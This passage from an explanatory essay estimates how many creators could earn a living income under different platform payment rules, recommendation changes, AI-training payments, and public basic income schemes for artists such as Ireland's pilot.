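| Cumulative exponent (z) | Median income | Creators earning $50,000 or more | The same, if the pool doubles |
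|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | $2,300 | 46,000 | 99,000 |
| 1.2 | $3,900 | 66,000 | 152,000 |
| 1.5 | $7,000 | 73,000 | 207,000 |
| 2 | $9,300 | 49,000 | 195,000 |
| 3 | $11,100 | 15,000 | 122,000 |
| Everyone earns the same | $13,200 | 0 | 0 |

As the money is shared more evenly, the median rises with each row of the table. But the number of people who earn a living income rises only up to a point, because the pool is too small to give everyone enough. Starting from z = 1.1, more even sharing alone would add at most about 27,000 people earning a living income. Doubling the pool without changing how evenly it is shared would add 53,000. Doing both would add about 160,000, roughly a tenth of the 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs.

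Actual incomes do not follow a pure Pareto distribution, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

### Paying from each listener's own subscription

Instead of dividing one pool of money by total plays, music services could send each listener's money only to the artists that listener plays.

Suppose two subscribers each contribute $7 a month to royalties. One plays only a star, 900 times, and the other plays only a local band, 100 times. The usual rule pools the money and divides it by share of plays, so the star gets $12.60 and the band gets $1.40. If each subscriber's $7 went only to the artists that subscriber played, the star and the band would get $7 each. The band gains because its fan listens less than the star's fan. If the band's fan listened more than the star's fan, the band would earn less under the new rule than under the usual one.

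The rule would also make fraud much less profitable, because a fake account could direct no more than its own subscription fee to the fraudster's songs, however many times it played them.

But artists as a group would still receive $14. Spotify pays out about $11 billion a year, so moving as much as 10% of it away from the stars would free $1.1 billion. Spread over 13 million uploaders, that is $85 each. If all of it went into incomes of $50,000, it would support 22,000 people worldwide, or about 73,000 if the rest of the recorded music market did the same. The real number would be much smaller, because labels would take their share first and no payment rule could direct the money that precisely. The change could enlarge the pool only if more people subscribed because they liked knowing where their money went.

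### Recommending lesser-known creators

Platforms could also send more viewers to creators who are not yet popular. TikTok has said that it deliberately mixes unfamiliar videos into people's feeds. Strauss and colleagues found no evidence on whether this has made earnings on TikTok more equal.

They propose several ways to encourage other platforms to do more:

- Companies could run longer tests of their recommendation systems, since showing new creators may cost some viewing now and pay off later.
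- Regulators could make platforms disclose how much weight they give to past popularity.
- Users could get a slider for choosing between popular and niche content.
- Creators could take their followers with them to a competing site, which Strauss and colleagues think might help more than the arrival of another platform would.

In the earlier model of popularity, moving z from 1.1 to 1.5, which adds the 27,000 people, means raising the share of attention that ignores popularity from 9% to 33%. Viewers might dislike that and watch less. But the pool could shrink by about a quarter before the number of people earning a living income fell back to where it started, so a platform that wanted to support more people would have some room to experiment.

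Actual changes have shown smaller effects. Netflix's improved recommendations slightly increased viewing and spread it a little more widely across titles, but the least popular titles gained almost nothing.

### Paying creators for AI training

Payments from AI developers would add money to the pool, and Shutterstock already passes some of these payments on to its photographers. The main alternatives Chaimanowong describes are statutory licensing and revenue sharing. Under statutory licensing, which the European Union has considered, the law sets the terms, so AI companies do not have to negotiate with each creator. Revenue sharing would distribute the revenue from an AI system according to how much each creator's work contributed to it.

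Measuring that contribution is hard. One method, Data Shapley, compares what a system earns with and without each creator's work. Suppose a model would earn $60 if trained on Ana's photographs alone, $40 if trained on Raj's alone, and $80 if trained on both. Ana adds $60 if her work comes first and $40 if it comes second, so she gets the average, $50. Raj gets the average of $40 and $20, which is $30. With two photographers this takes three training runs. With 30 photographers it would take about a billion, so in practice the method suits a few large data suppliers.

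Chaimanowong proposes a simpler scheme in which a platform uses some of its own revenue to reward human-made work that audiences want and AI undersupplies. In his model, this raises the platform's profit because audiences leave when AI makes too much of the same thing. Creators gain even before the audience grows, since the rewards come out of the platform's share.

AI developers may also have a reason to keep paying for new human work, because models trained on too much AI output can get worse, an effect researchers call model collapse.

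AI companies would have to pay creators very large sums to support many people. WPP forecasts that advertising in AI search results will exceed $120 billion in 2030. If AI companies gave American creators a tenth of that, the $12 billion would fund 240,000 incomes of $50,000, or about $4,300 each if divided equally among 2.8 million creators. Payments for past work would also go to people who already have a large body of it, which someone who just lost an office job does not.

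### A public income for artists

Ireland has tested the most direct solution, having the government pay artists. From August 2022 to February 2026, it gave €325 a week, or €16,900 a year, to 2,000 arts workers chosen at random from about 8,000 eligible applicants, according to *Update on Ireland’s Basic Income for the Arts* (Baker, 2026). About 1,000 others formed a control group. Because the choice was random, differences between the groups are good evidence of what the money did.

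*Basic Income for the Arts*, a press release from Ireland's Department of Culture, Communications and Sport, reports that recipients of the basic income spent 11 more hours a week on creative work than the control group. A later cost-benefit analysis found that their income from art rose by more than €500 a month, while income from other work fell by about €280. They were also 38 percentage points less likely to claim unemployment payments.

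The department's *Basic Income for the Arts pilot produced over €100 million* reports a benefit to society of €1.39 for every €1 spent, but most of that benefit was not money from audiences. It attributes almost €80 million to recipients' better psychological wellbeing and €16.9 million to the value audiences got from the recipients' work. The net cost to the government was just under €72 million.

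The yearly totals in the same analysis show a smaller gain in earnings than the monthly averages do. Between 2023 and 2025, recipients earned €21.8 million more from art and €19.2 million less from other work. That is a net gain of about €36 a month each, compared with €220 based on the monthly averages. On these totals, every €100 the government spent raised recipients' arts earnings by about €20. Some of that may have come from commissions that other artists would otherwise have won, in which case total arts income grew by even less.

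In a similar program, New York gave 2,400 artists $1,000 a month for 18 months. *Testing the Empirical Validity of the Work Preference Labor Supply Model* (2026) compares recipients with similar artists who did not get the money. Recipients spent 3.9 more hours a week on art and 2.4 fewer on other work, but earned less from both. The comparison was not randomized, so the Irish results are better evidence on earnings. Both studies found that artists with a guaranteed income make more art, which adds to the supply.

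Ireland has now made the scheme permanent, with 2,000 places for three years at a time. *The Arts Council welcomes funding increase in Budget 2027* (Casey, 2026) puts its full-year cost at €34.4 million. A US scheme of the same size relative to population would support about 125,000 people. Paying 1.5 million people the Irish amount, about $20,000 a year, would cost $30 billion a year, and each would still need another $30,000 to reach a living income. Taxpayers would provide the money, so it would be a public income for displaced workers rather than a job in an attention market.

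A larger scheme might also attract more people into the arts. Sanders and Piggott (2026) raise this possibility about Ireland's permanent scheme in *What happens when you give artists free money?*. ArtReview's *Universal Basic Income for Artists* objects that artists' pay is low because too many compete for the same work, and that an income payment does not change this. More than 10,000 people applied for Ireland's 2,000 new places. The 8,000 or more who miss out will compete for audiences with recipients who can afford to charge less.
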